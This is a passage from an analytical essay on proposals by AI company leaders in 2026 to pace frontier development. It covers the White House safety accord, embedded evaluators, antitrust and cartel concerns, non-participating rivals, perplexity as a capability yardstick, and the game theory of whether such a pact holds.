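*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival developers supported Dario Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

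In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compares Anthropic and OpenAI's position to a prisoner's dilemma, since neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stock prices fell after the announcements. Even sincere leaders therefore had a strong reason not to follow through.

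The White House accepted the calls for safety but not for a slowdown. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei signed but said it was only a start. The same day, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

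At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. The table shows how far the main ideas had progressed by early December.

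| Measure | Who supported it | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI promised it | Anthropic admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI; OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations |
| Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies signed the accord | The commitments remained voluntary |
| A common limit on the pace of development | Leaders of four companies endorsed the idea | OpenAI and Anthropic were still discussing how to measure it |
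| Agreement with China | Amodei proposed it | The White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

The promise to let in evaluators is the clearest example of one the companies kept. Evaluators can find out whether a company follows its own safety rules, but they don't slow any company down.

### Would a pact protect the leaders?

Competitors in a wasteful race gain if they all hold back, but members of a cartel also gain by holding back together. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September). If the companies did slow down, the subscribers would be paying for models that improved more slowly.

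Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman thought safety work didn't have to wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

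A limit on everyone's pace would also tend to preserve the competitors' current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. That objection is a good reason to have someone outside the industry set the limit, but not to reject a limit altogether.

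David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election tactic. That test is unfair. A company that slows down alone loses to its competitors, so it may refuse even if it sincerely wants everyone to slow down.

The contents of an agreement would be better evidence. If it required the same tests of every powerful model, the main effect on customers would be some delay. If it also fixed prices, divided up customers or set conditions that only the largest companies could meet, it would look much more like a cartel. Because an agreement could include both kinds of terms, the antitrust experts' preference for guidance over a broad exemption seems sensible.

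### Rivals who don't join

Chinese developers took no part in the September statements or the White House accord, and Berkowitz found no similar change of mind in China. Amodei accepts that this limits what American companies can do. If they slow down by more than their lead, developers who haven't slowed will pass them.

Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are six months ahead and halve their pace. A rival that continues at full speed will draw level after a year. The lead therefore gives the companies a limited amount of time for safety work, which they can use only once. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which would extend that time by slowing the rival. The time would also be longer if the rival makes part of its progress by copying the leaders, because it would then slow down when they do.

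Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to include in a pact. A government can make a company withdraw a service, but nobody can recall copies already on thousands of private computers. A pact could still cover the training of larger models, because few organisations have enough chips to train them. But a cheap open model may take customers from companies that delay their own models.

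Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, also notes that other forces kept pushing for acceleration, including the US government, which didn't want to lose its lead over China. A government in that position is itself a competitor, so it can't play the breeder's role for the whole race.

Amodei thinks the United States and China could first agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped each side's missiles but left both with a deterrent.

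### What a limit needs

Missiles suit a treaty partly because inspectors can count them. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct words in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

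exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. One that gives each a probability of one in five predicts better and has a perplexity of 5.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. Similarly, trees limited in height could still compete by spreading their crowns. The STOC cap has the same weakness, because it limits papers per author but not the number of authors.

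Muir avoided this problem by selecting for the result he wanted instead of limiting pecking. AI developers can't easily do the same, because nobody can measure a model's total benefit to the public before its release. Regulators will have to base a limit on several partial measures and revise them as companies find ways around them.

Any pact also depends on cheating being discovered soon enough. Suppose two developers play the game in the payoff table every month, with a 10 per cent chance each month that the race ends. Each gets 4 a month while both show restraint. If one secretly escalates, it gets 5 a month until the other finds out, after which both escalate and get 3. The cheater gains 1 for each month of secrecy and loses 1 for each month after that, so it benefits if the race is more likely than not to end before the other finds out. With these numbers, the pact holds if cheating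 is discovered within six months, but not if it takes seven.

Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay, so Amodei is right to base the other steps on them. But their current terms only partly suit this purpose. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) says that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. These terms may be reasonable protection for trade secrets, but a rival needs to learn of a breach quickly, even if it never learns the details.

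The number of rivals matters because one defector can restart a race. If each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to a pact, a pact of six has a 74 per cent chance of holding, but a pact of twenty has only a 36 per cent chance. The six companies that signed the White House accord are few enough to watch each other. That may change if training powerful models becomes cheaper and more companies can compete.

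Amodei also expects companies to compete on safety, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This approach changes the reward for being careful, so it needs no treaty or measure of capability. Amodei's company benefits from this account, but the mechanism is plausible because developers compete hard for researchers. However, a company may find it easier to look careful than to be careful, and recruits, like peahens, can reward only what they can see.
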